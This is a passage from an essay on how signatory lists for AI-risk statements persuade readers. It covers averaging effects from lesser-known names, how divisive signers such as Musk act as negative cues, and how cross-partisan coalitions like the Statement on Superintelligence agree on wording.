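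Speero also reran the smoking study, with about 300 people reading each list. The shorter list made the consequences of smoking seem slightly more serious, at 6.59 against 6.37 out of 7, but the longer one made smoking seem riskier, at 6.46 against 6.06. It's hard to see why averaging would apply to one question and not the other. In six further tests on other products, most results leaned weakly towards a penalty. But people valued a camera at about $50 more when it came with a spare battery, perhaps because the advertisement showed the battery.

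These results suggest that a weak addition sometimes hurts a little and that the early studies overstated how much. In the iPod rerun, the penalty was about 0.11 standard deviations. An experiment on signatory lists would need about 1,250 people for each version of the list to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. Everyone could read the same sentence about AI risk. One group could see it with three famous names, a second with those three plus five lesser-known names, and a third with the five additional names under a separate heading.

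### Judging one list or comparing two

Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, accepted that it matters whether people see one package or two. They reported four studies in which people averaged the items in a package when judging it alone and added them when comparing it with another. In one study, law professors assessed the CVs of candidates for a job at a law school. Listing middle-tier publications alongside a higher-tier one hurt a candidate when the professors judged the CV alone, but helped when they compared two CVs side by side.

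The professors knew how to assess academic work, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from averaging. In another study, each added mildly favourable item lowered ratings a little further when people judged a package alone, and raised them a little further when they compared packages. If signatory lists work the same way, the tenth obscure name would do about as much harm as the first. The formula predicts instead that each extra name matters less as the list gets longer.

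Krüger has another explanation, that comparisons help because they make people notice the extra item. He and his colleagues showed 78 people eight product bundles, then showed the descriptions again with some details changed. People who had compared each bundle with the main product alone noticed an average of 2.7 of the six changes to the extras. People who had seen only the bundles noticed 1.5. On this account, someone judging a package alone overlooks its weaker parts more than they mark it down for them, and a reader who skims a signatory list would likewise overlook obscure names.

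Most members of the public come across one AI statement at a time, so lesser-known names could weaken the list for them. To a legislative aide comparing two petitions, a longer list of qualified people probably looks better. The organiser is also comparing when he looks at drafts with and without the extra names, so his impression that the longer list is stronger is poor evidence of how it will strike someone who sees only the final version.

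### When more sources persuade more

Other experiments give organisers a reason to want many signers. Harkins and Petty (1981) found that students were more persuaded when three people each gave a different argument for a proposal than when one person gave all three. They thought each new speaker made listeners think afresh about what was said, which helps if the arguments are good. In later experiments, this advantage appeared only when the sources seemed independent or represented different perspectives.

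This result and averaging can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In Harkins and Petty's experiments, each additional speaker brought an argument, whereas the signers of a one-sentence statement add only their names. An organiser who wants the benefit of several sources could ask signers to explain in a sentence or two why they signed. *Pacing the Frontier* did this with its optional comments, and a little-known engineer's specific reason for concern could be worth more to a reader than a famous name alone.

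The independence condition also affects which lesser-known people are worth adding. Ten researchers from one laboratory may look like a group that signed together. A hospital safety engineer or a nuclear inspector could add a separate perspective, even if nobody recognises the name.

There is also evidence that the number of sources matters less than it seems to. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues found, in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, that people became more susceptible to false eyewitness claims when the claims were repeated, whether by one witness or several. A signatory list presents its claim once, however many people sign it. Signers could do more for the claim by repeating it in interviews, lectures and local newspapers, and hundreds of lesser-known people might be more useful for this than a few busy celebrities.

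People may add up the items in a list or average them, depending on how closely they are reading. The blog post *We Add Near, Average Far* argues that distracted readers average, because estimating a total takes more effort than estimating a typical value. It therefore recommends leaving minor publications off a CV. But two experiments point the other way. In the exercise study by Weaver, Hock and Garcia, people who enjoy thinking hard intended to exercise less after reading ten reasons (3.66 out of 7) than after reading three (4.99). People who enjoy it less leaned towards the longer list, but the difference was not significant.

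Weaver, Hock and Garcia also describe a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo on a plan for new university exams. Students who thought the exams would start the following year found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine bad ones. Those who thought the exams were ten years away found the nine more persuasive, apparently because there were more of them. By analogy, a casual reader may be impressed that a statement has a thousand signers, while someone who follows AI policy closely looks at who they are. The analogy is imperfect because an obscure expert isn't equivalent to a bad argument, and a close reader is also the most likely to know that an unfamous signer does excellent work.

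### The names and titles readers see

Hardly anyone reads a list of several hundred names to the end, so the order of the names can matter more than who is on it. In an alphabetical list of 20 famous people and 280 others, the first 15 names would include one famous person on average. If the organiser put the famous people first, all 15 would be famous. With the values from the earlier example, the mild reader would end up at 7.0 after seeing the alphabetical list and at 8.75 after seeing the one with the famous people first.

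News reports have a similar effect. When a journalist names three signers and gives the total, the lesser-known names only add to the count, and readers don't average them in with the famous ones. Adding the forty assistant professors therefore does almost nothing to weaken the list for those readers. It weakens the list mainly for people who visit the statement's website, including reporters deciding whether to cover it.

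A good description can make up for a lack of fame. The students in Birnbaum and colleagues' car experiment never learned the friends' names, and knew only what they read in a paragraph about each friend's training and skills. The estimated weight of a friend's opinion rose from 0.145 for the ordinary driver to 0.745 for the expert mechanic. The guide price had a weight of 0.255, so students trusted an anonymous mechanic's judgement much more than a standard reference work.

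A signatory list has room for only a few words about each person, so organisers should choose informative ones. Most readers would learn little from "Andrew Barto, professor emeritus", but "co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning" would show them why his opinion matters. An employer's name can do the same for an engineer at OpenAI. If a signer has no relevant expertise, it would be dishonest to describe them so vaguely that readers can't tell. It may be better to put such people in a separate part of the list.

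Krüger's last experiment offers some support for separating a list into tiers. He and his colleagues showed 150 people a coffee maker that came with a milk frother. When the two were pictured side by side, people who saw only this offer rated it 4.76 out of 7. When each item had its own frame, which made the frother look like an extra, the rating rose to 5.44. That was nearly as high as the 5.62 from people who could compare the offer with a coffee maker sold without the frother.

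Weaver, Hock and Garcia similarly suggested that putting arguments on separate pages might stop people from blending them into one impression, but they didn't test it. A statement on AI could do the equivalent by listing invited signers in a first section and members of the public in a second, with a count for each. Readers could then consider the experts' expertise separately from the number of public signers. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* already used separate headings for its signers and endorsers.

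### A vetted list and an open one

The 2023 extinction statement began with about 300 vetted signers, whereas anyone could sign that year's pause letter. Their reception can't show which approach works better, but the averaging model helps explain the risks of each.

The pause letter's thousands of unknown signers probably did little to dilute the famous ones, because people saw the names at the top and a large total, and nobody averages every name on a list. Taken literally, the model implies that the famous signers added almost nothing. If 30 of the letter's 31,810 names were worth 9 and the rest were worth 6, the average would be 6.0, as if Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio had never signed.

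The false signatures that the open form allowed were a more serious problem, and they are much easier to keep off a list of 300. With a short list, readers can also quickly see that most of the signers have relevant positions, without having to rely on the total number of signatures.

A curated list leaves out lesser-known names, which are valuable in themselves if the aim is to create common knowledge among researchers. A junior researcher learns more about her own position from seeing people at her own level on the list than from seeing Hinton, especially if they work in her department. She also recognises many names that the general public doesn't, so a list that looks diluted to a newspaper reader may look impressive to her.

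Elected officials may also have reason to add signers up rather than average them. Every signer who lives in a representative's district is another potential vote, and a less distinguished constituent doesn't make the others count for less. Team Human's request for postal codes therefore makes sense for an open pledge aimed at legislators, even though most of its signers have no expertise in AI.

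An organiser who wants both prominent names and broad public support can collect them at different times. Nearly all the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence joined after its launch, too late to draw attention away from Prince Harry and Hinton in the first news reports. Organisers can invite and check the experts first, publish their names with informative titles, and then open a separate list to everyone else.

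## Disliked and controversial signatories

A controversial signer can reduce support for a statement in two ways. Readers who dislike the signer may turn against it, and people who agree with it may refuse to sign, withdraw or publicly distance themselves. Experiments on political endorsements suggest that a disliked name repels opponents more than it attracts supporters. The best-known case in AI is Elon Musk's signature on the pause letter of March 2023. His name helped put the letter in the headlines and made it easier for critics to attack, but most of the researchers who objected would probably have done so without him.

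### Endorsements that put people off

A *negative cue* is an endorsement that lowers support among people who dislike the endorser. It does more harm than an endorsement people ignore. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, Pravda's name left students' opinions about submarines unchanged on balance, whereas a negative cue would have turned them against the claim it was attached to.

This reaction can be sensible. If a voter thinks a politician usually wants things that are bad for her, his support for a bill is some evidence against it. She may also not want to be on his side, in which case learning more about the bill may not change her mind.

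Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, tested how a party leader's support for a policy affected public opinion of it during the 2008 US presidential campaign. He asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, two issues on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position, so he could truthfully attribute the same policy to either man. One randomly chosen group read only the policy, another read that Obama supported it, and a third read that McCain did.

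Endorsements by the candidates McCain and Obama did not raise support for a policy within their own parties, Nicholson explained in a 2014 summary for the American Journal of Political Science. But people were more likely to oppose a policy if they read that the other party's candidate backed it. *Polarizing Cues* also covers an experiment with President George W. Bush, whose endorsement put off Democrats without winning over Republicans. Party labels did not have this effect, which is a reason to worry more about a famous politician on a list than about an obscure one from the same party.

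These were presidential candidates in the middle of a campaign, when party feeling is near its strongest. Few signers of AI statements provoke similar feelings. Supporters may also have already held the view their candidate endorsed, so the endorsement could not have changed their opinion much.

In 2006 a well-known liberal group endorsed the Democratic candidates in two close Pennsylvania state legislature races and sent canvassers to its core supporters and to Republicans it thought might switch sides. In a field experiment on this campaign, the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny found that Republicans treated the endorsement as a negative cue, a reason to vote the other way. The group had expected to persuade these Republicans, so an organiser's guess about whom a name will attract can be badly wrong.

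The canvass also helped some Republicans who paid little attention to politics, by showing them which candidate a liberal group preferred. A name can put people off only if they know what the person stands for. A little-known signatory with extreme views may therefore do no harm at first, but a lot of harm once a journalist reports those views.

Under the averaging model, one disliked name could do a lot of damage. In the earlier example, a reader with a mild prior view reached 8.0 out of 10 after seeing three famous names. Suppose a fourth signer has a value of 1 for her. If he counts as much as each of the others, she drops to 6.6. If every headline features him and he counts three times as much, she drops to 5.0, which is where she started. These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest why a disliked signer is a bigger problem at the top of a news report than in the middle of a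 long list.

### What endorsing Joe Biden did to trust in Nature

Scientists who sign a statement may also worry about their own reputations. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) studied how endorsing Joe Biden for president in 2020 affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump.

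| Outcome | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Asked to read a Nature article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
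| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

*Effects of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations, from Zhang.*

Nature's endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal far more than it raised Biden supporters' trust. With effects of this size, about 89 percent of an audience would have to be Biden supporters for the endorsement not to lower average trust in the journal's knowledge.

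The loss of trust also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from Nature. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, while the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had. Some of the distrust spread to American scientists in general, who had no say in what the journal published. Yet reading the endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

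The last row of the table is more reassuring. Participants read in a quotation attributed to Nature that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Zhang reminded the first group that the journal had endorsed Biden. Trump supporters in that group were about as likely to believe in human-caused climate change as those who had never heard of the endorsement. Evidently, people can come to distrust a source without changing their minds about its claims. But most Americans have had firm opinions on climate change for years, and distrust of a source might do more damage to a claim about AI.

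Signing an AI statement is usually much less partisan than endorsing a presidential candidate. Zhang contrasts his results with an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. This suggests that a computer scientist can call for an AI treaty without much risk to her reputation. The risk grows if readers see the statement as one party's work, perhaps because its most famous signer is campaigning for that party. Neither experiment shows whether a scientist loses credibility just by appearing on the same list as a politician.

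Surprise made the effect worse. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. Scientists with no political record may therefore lose more trust by taking a side than those whose politics are already well known. Zhang questioned people only once, so the distrust may have faded within weeks. Participants also read the journal's criticism of Trump, not just its endorsement of Biden, and the criticism alone might have offended Trump's supporters.

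### Endorsements by celebrities and by Donald Trump

Celebrity endorsements can work very well when few people dislike the celebrity. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's support won Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They compared places where her magazine and the books she recommended sold well with places where they didn't. Nearly all the voters were choosing between Democrats, so hardly anyone had a partisan reason to resent her choice.

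For general elections, however, *Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* cites earlier research by Ballard, Hassell and Heseltine, who found evidence that Trump's endorsement lowered Republican candidates' chances in the 2018 midterms. His name presumably pleased many Republicans, but the candidates also needed votes from people who strongly disliked him. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and the two endorsers differ in almost every respect. Still, both findings fit the explanation that the same kind of endorsement can help or hurt depending on who else hears it.

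Organisers of AI statements usually want support from both parties, so their position is closer to that of a candidate in a general election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Nicholson found that partisans may oppose a policy they would otherwise support if the wrong politician endorses it. A signer who made AI regulation look like one party's cause could therefore split that majority.

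### Musk as a cue

No experiment described here has randomly varied Musk's name under a warning about AI. The closest evidence comes from surveys about his cars. In *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles*, Flores, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found that the gap in willingness depended on how people saw Musk. According to PsyPost's *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals*, the researchers ran four surveys between November 2023 and March 2025, each with 500 to nearly 700 participants. They randomly assigned people to say how likely they were to buy either a "Tesla" or an "electric vehicle". From May 2024 they also asked people to rate Musk's warmth and competence.

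The random assignment shows that the word "Tesla" put liberals off, but not that Musk was the reason, because Teslas also differ from other electric cars in price, styling and reputation. The experimenters also didn't randomly assign people's opinions of Musk, and someone who dislikes Teslas for other reasons may come to dislike him as a result. Buying a car also costs a lot of money and is visible to other people, unlike agreeing with a sentence.

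Evidence from these years is a better guide to how people would receive a new letter signed by Musk than to how they received the 2023 one. In March 2023 he had owned Twitter for about five months and was already controversial, but he had not yet backed Trump's 2024 campaign with more than a quarter of a billion dollars or spent the first months of 2025 cutting federal agencies for Trump's administration. His name is now tied to a political side in a way it wasn't then. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 American adults about him in January 2026 and found that only 13 percent, the group most likely to follow his lead, had a very favourable view.

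### How the pause letter became Musk's letter

Musk was one of many who signed the pause letter, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said Musk had no role in drafting it. The press still treated him as its main author, or at least its most newsworthy signer. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), Fortune's report on the launch, opened with a photograph of Musk. Two days later, Reuters called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign" in a headline. Readers who saw only these headlines might not have learned that leading AI researchers also wanted a pause.

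Musk's donations made it harder for the organisers to treat him as just another signer. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, correcting an earlier description of it as the primary donor. In 2015, Musk had also pledged $10 million to the institute for AI safety research. Nobody has shown that his donations influenced the letter, but readers who learn about them may stop seeing his signature as independent support.

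Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found a similar effect on party supporters in three survey experiments. People tend to adopt the positions their party endorses, but they did so significantly less when they read information implying that the party took its position because of lobbyists and campaign donors. An AI nonprofit isn't a political party, and most readers of a short news report never learn who funds the nonprofit. But journalists and officials often do, and they are among the people organisers most want to reach.

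Musk also had a commercial interest. He had co-founded OpenAI and later left its board. A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back more than companies still catching up. In March 2023, shortly before the letter appeared, he registered an AI company, which became xAI.

Tegmark told Reuters it was "quite hilarious" that people accused Musk of trying to slow down the competition. "This is not about one company," he said. This is a convincing defence of the letter, since Musk didn't write it and many other signers had no company to protect, but it doesn't show why Musk himself signed. As with the executives who signed the extinction statement, a sceptic could ignore Musk's signature and still take the other names seriously.

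### Objections to Musk and objections to the letter

The letter cited 12 pieces of research, and four of the researchers it cited told Reuters or wrote on Twitter that they disagreed with the letter. Three of them, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had written about the risks that present-day AI already poses.

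Angelina McMillan-Major and her stochastic parrots co-authors also published a joint reply. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing that "it is indeed time to act". But they wanted people to worry about companies that exploit others and concentrate power, and called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary.

| Objection | Who made it | Target |
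|---|---|---|
| It is unclear what counts as "more powerful than GPT4" | Mitchell | The demand |
| The letter neglects harm that AI companies are doing now | Mitchell, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major | The argument |
| AI can worsen threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence | Dori-Hacohen | The argument |
| The letter's account of AI benefits the institute's supporters | Mitchell | The organiser and its backers |
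| Musk is a poor person to warn about misinformation | Dori-Hacohen | Musk |

*Objections reported by Reuters and Fox Business.*

Only the last objection would have disappeared if Musk had not signed. Mitchell's remark about the institute's supporters might have sounded less pointed without him, but she mainly objected to the letter's priorities. Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wanted a different letter, so a different list of signers would not have won them over.

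A signer's own conduct can become part of the story. Because of Dori-Hacohen's complaint about Musk, part of the Reuters report was about Twitter's policies instead of AI. The letter warned that AI could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth", and she called it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign this, given a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought the company. Twitter was also about to start charging for research data, which she said had directly affected her laboratory's work. Her charge of hypocrisy doesn't refute the warning, since a person who spreads misinformation may still be right that AI will spread more of it.

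Tegmark replied that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. Scholars follow this convention and regularly cite people they disagree with. In a public letter, however, the footnotes can look like a second list of supporters. Mitchell and her co-authors had never signed, but they evidently felt they had to say where they stood. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by its contents. An organiser could avoid some of this confusion by warning researchers before citing them, and by leaving out those who object unless the argument depends on their work.

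### People who stay off the list

The researchers who objected were easy to count because they spoke to the press. Someone who declines an invitation because Musk has signed usually tells only the organiser, if anyone. Some people withdrew their support for the pause letter, but we can't attribute those withdrawals to Musk because false signatures and disagreements about the text were also possible reasons.

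Organisers are better placed to find out, because they can ask people who decline whether they object to the wording, the organiser or another signer. The answers would be more useful than guesses based on public critics, who were often unlikely to sign anyway. If someone agrees with the whole statement but won't appear beside a particular signer, the organiser has lost a signature because of that signer.

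An organiser's own record can also put people off. In January 2023, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute had offered money to a foundation connected with Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish news site. Tegmark had signed a letter of intent for $100,000. The institute said that it had first judged the application favourably but rejected it after investigating further. It also said that it had paid the foundation nothing and would never knowingly support a racist or antisemitic group.

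If the institute's account is right, its checks worked, but only after its president had signed a document that journalists could quote. The dispute was about two months old when the pause letter came out. Reuters reported no objections to the letter that mentioned the dispute, so its reporting gives no sign that the dispute drove the public criticism. It could still have mattered to someone deciding whether to sign, because signing publicly associates a person with the organiser as well as the text. A signer can evaluate a 22-word statement in a minute, but would need much longer to look into the organiser's grants.

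### Readers whom only a divisive signer can reach

A name that repels some readers may still be worth including if it persuades others whom no other name on the list would persuade. Imagine a reader who distrusts academics and whose initial view of the statement is 3 out of 10. If three famous scientists each have a value of 3 for him and each count as much as his initial view, he stays at 3. Adding a fourth such scientist would leave him there, but adding a politician he admires, with a value of 9 and three times the weight of each scientist, would raise him to about 5.6.

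Nicholson's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this happens often, because even presidential candidates failed to persuade their own parties. But voters in 2008 had probably heard their side's views on immigration many times. Many people have heard much less about superintelligence from politicians they trust, so an endorsement could tell them something new.

A politician or religious leader may also choose words that scientists wouldn't. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations about AI on American voters. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" as part of their work. Forty-four percent agreed with the much harsher claim by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against "the working man", his freedom and his worth. The investor Marc Andreessen did worst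 of the five people quoted. Each quotation made a different claim, so the poll doesn't measure the influence of the names. But it does suggest that many voters agree with criticism of AI that is about work and morality and doesn't mention extinction.

Organisers can easily misjudge whom a signatory will reach. In Engagious' focus groups, a script citing Musk alongside Sam Altman and Dario Amodei convinced liberals more than conservatives, even though by 2026 Musk might seem an obvious choice for reaching conservatives. Organisers may therefore want to test a name on the intended audience before relying on it.

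A divisive signer may also do less harm to a statement's reception when people from the other side sign it too. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so readers would have had trouble linking it to one party.

A controversial signatory can also attract press coverage. If Musk's signature meant that ten times as many people heard of the pause letter, the organisers might reasonably have accepted that some of them would like it less because of him. This argument is stronger for an organiser who wants a debate than for one who wants a bill passed, because a legislator may need votes from the people his name offended.

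### Why excluding people by their politics is costly

Leaving out everyone controversial does not make a list neutral. If an organiser turns away prominent Republicans because Democrats dislike them, Republican readers will see a list made up mostly of their opponents. This replaces one negative cue with another and makes Republicans less likely to join the next statement.

Signatories' reputations also change after they sign. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's research letter in 2015, when he was far less associated with partisan politics. No organiser could have predicted how readers would see his name ten years later. Removing people whenever they become unpopular would make the list unreliable as a record of who agreed, and each removal would itself make news.

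Exclusion is even harder on an open list. Staff can check whether signatures are genuine, but they can't consistently screen tens of thousands of people for unacceptable politics. A signer they reject can also publicise the rejection. The simplest rule is to accept every genuine signature and say clearly that signers endorse only the text.

An organiser can accept a signature without promoting it. He still chooses whom to invite first, whose names go at the top, and who talks to reporters. These choices may have limited effect when one signer is as famous as Musk, since editors will find his name wherever it appears. When a statement launches, organisers can at least disclose any donations from signers. Had the institute done this with the pause letter, readers would have learned about the Musk Foundation's support from the institute rather than from reporters.

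The case for keeping someone out is stronger when the problem bears directly on the statement. A person who has lied about AI, or who would profit from the exact policy proposed, weakens the claim that the signers are giving honest advice. This standard applies equally to people of any party. By this standard, Musk's politics were a smaller concern in 2023 than his position as a potential competitor of the company that the pause would have affected most.

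The organiser of a curated list can ask the ten people he least wants to lose whether they would sign beside a particular person. If three say no, he knows before publishing that including that person would lose him those three. The benefit of including that person is harder to predict, so he should be wary of giving up three respected experts to reach an audience he only assumes is there.

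## Broad alliances and the wording they can agree on

Readers have some reason to take a warning more seriously when political opponents sign it together, because loyalty to one side can't explain all the signatures. Experiments on climate change and studies of lobbying partly support this. But opponents can usually agree only on a text that leaves out or blurs their differences, and some people who signed AI statements have said that they didn't hold the views readers took the text to express. A broader list of signers can therefore help a statement reach more people, but readers can infer less from it about what the signers think.

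### Why agreement between opponents is informative

An *unexpected endorser* is a backer whose known interests or politics would lead the audience to expect opposition. The lawyer in the river experiment was an unexpected endorser when he had ties to industry but argued for an expensive clean-up. A list signed by both Democrats and Republicans works similarly, because a motive that explains the Democrats' signatures probably won't explain the Republicans'.

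Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 20 percent chance of being true. An opposition politician would sign a statement of the claim with 80 percent probability if it were true and 60 percent if it were false, because the claim embarrasses the government either way. His signature should raise the reader's estimate only to 25 percent, and ten colleagues with the same motive would add little. A politician from the governing party would sign with 30 percent probability if the claim were true and 5 percent if it were false. If he signs too, her estimate should rise from 25 to 67 percent.

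This depends on the two politicians having different motives. If the second one resents technology companies, he might have a 25 percent chance of signing even if the claim were false, and then his name would raise her estimate only to 29 percent. Many people on the left and the right dislike large technology companies, for different reasons, so an alliance between them against those companies is less surprising than their disagreements on other subjects would suggest.

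### Republicans who accept climate science

Benegal and Scruggs tested unexpected endorsers in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018). They ran two online experiments, with 970 and 1,338 participants (described in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, The Monkey Cage, 2018). Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician denied or challenged the scientific consensus on climate change. One group read only the article, while the others also read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

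The scientists' correction made people moderately more likely to accept that there is a consensus. But Republicans and independents responded most to the correction from a Republican, especially when judging how serious climate change is, where it had up to 15 percent more effect than the scientists' correction. A correction from a Democrat had only slightly more effect than no correction.

Republican readers may have trusted a Republican's correction because it came from their own party, not because it surprised them. The other readers' answers are harder to explain that way. Democrats agreed with climate science more when a Republican corrected the article than when a Democrat did, and independents who leaned towards neither party were also most likely to accept the consensus after a Republican's correction. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that people listened because Republicans rarely take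 this position and can suffer politically when they do. They mention Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

They did not test that explanation against others. Participants had also just read a Republican denying the science, so they learned from the correction that Republicans disagreed among themselves. Someone who saw a Republican's signature on an AI statement without reading anything beforehand wouldn't learn that. More importantly, Americans know which party to expect on each side of the climate debate but have much weaker expectations about AI. A reader who doesn't expect a Republican to oppose AI regulation won't be surprised when he supports it.

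The same signer can also surprise one audience and repel another. A Democrat may be impressed that a Republican congressman accepts climate science, but still be put off by a statement signed by Steve Bannon, whose name counts against it for many people on the left.

### Diverse coalitions and the attention an issue gets

Officials might also care about a broad alliance because, when businesses and campaign groups that normally fight each other support the same bill, a politician can vote for it without making an enemy of either. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined when such alliances help, using data on 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

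On issues with heavy lobbying, coalitions that united different types of interests were significantly more likely to get what they wanted than less diverse ones. On issues with little lobbying, diverse coalitions did worse. Junk gives two reasons to expect this. Policymakers have more to fear from an unpopular decision when many groups are watching, so they value evidence of broad support. Coalition members also have more reason to overcome their differences when they face many competitors. When there is little lobbying, the partners still have to coordinate and risk their reputations, but they gain little in return.

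The coalitions in the study were not randomly assigned, and groups may be more willing to join unlikely partners when they already expect to win or when the proposal is moderate. The coalitions were also actively lobbying, whereas someone who signs an AI statement may do nothing else for it. Signing takes a minute, so the difficulty of working together matters much less. The first reason, that officials want to know who would object, is the main one that applies to signatory lists.

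On that reading, a call to ban superintelligence should benefit from a politically mixed list of signatories, because the demand is prominent and has powerful opponents. A proposal to change the technical standards for testing AI models might do better with a dozen specialists, because few voters will hear about it and the officials working on it need people who can answer detailed questions.

American evidence complicates this. The Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) summarises political scientist Maraam Dwidar's study of joint comments on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different types of organisation, but they didn't favour those from bipartisan coalitions. Coalitions also had more influence when an issue attracted less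 attention. The two studies don't contradict each other directly, since Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones, and civil servants who write rules don't face voters. But Dwidar's result is a reason not to assume that a mix of Republicans and Democrats impresses everyone in government.

Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, reports that later work by Dwidar found that partisan diversity does predict influence on agency rules, so the question isn't settled. His own mathematical model gives officials a reason to be suspicious of alliances. In the model, two groups want different policies, and each can pay to investigate whether a policy would work. If one good result is enough to convince the policymaker, groups that lobby separately compete for her approval and have to show her what they found. If they form a coalition behind one policy, they can investigate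 again after a bad result and, if the new result is good, show her only that one.

In one of Dodyk's numerical examples, a policy starts with a 25 percent chance of being good, and a single good result raises that to 60 percent. If the policymaker knows that a coalition had two tries and would hide a failure, she should put the chance at only about 51 percent. That may still be enough to persuade her, and her decisions will be worse on average. When she needs to see two good results, the groups have to combine what they know, so she can end up better informed than if they had lobbied separately.

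People who sign a joint statement have a similar incentive to keep quiet about their doubts. If an AI scientist and a preacher published separate warnings, they might criticise each other's reasoning, and a reader could learn from the argument. When they sign the same sentence, the reader sees only the conclusion they share.

### How the Statement on Superintelligence brought its signers together

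The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the most deliberate attempt so far to build a politically broad list. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted signatories from beyond the group that had argued about AI risk for years. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Max Tegmark said in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He hoped to stigmatise the race to build superintelligence so thoroughly that the US government would step in.

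The list has people who could speak to very different audiences. Castanet reported that the organisers were trying to appeal to President Trump's political movement by including Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, although Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI development. Susan Rice had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. The religious signers included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release whose web page is dated five months after the launch, introduced Prince Harry and his wife Meghan as "digital safety advocates", which gave readers a reason for their presence other than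 fame.

All of them signed a text of about 30 words, which sets two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The comments that some signers attached show how differently they understood the text.

| Signer | Known as | Comment | What it suggests about building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
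| Yoshua Bengio | AI scientist | "To safely advance toward superintelligence", researchers must learn to design AI that cannot harm people | Acceptable once it is safe and the public has a say |
| Stuart Russell | AI scientist | "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" | Acceptable with adequate safety measures |
| Stephen Fry | Actor | There is "simply no need" for it, and by definition people could not understand or control it | Never acceptable |
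| Johnnie Moore | Evangelical leader | Creating it is "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and also unnecessary | Never acceptable |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Actor | Companies want AI that will "groom our kids" and make money from advertising | Unclear; he objects mainly to what companies would do with it |

*Comments from Hardin. The last column is an interpretation.*

Bengio and Russell treat the two conditions as ones that researchers and the public could one day meet. If Fry is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the safety condition is impossible to meet and the prohibition is permanent. The sentence is compatible with both views, so both sides could sign it honestly. Another signer, a scientist writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", which is hard to reconcile with Russell's comment.

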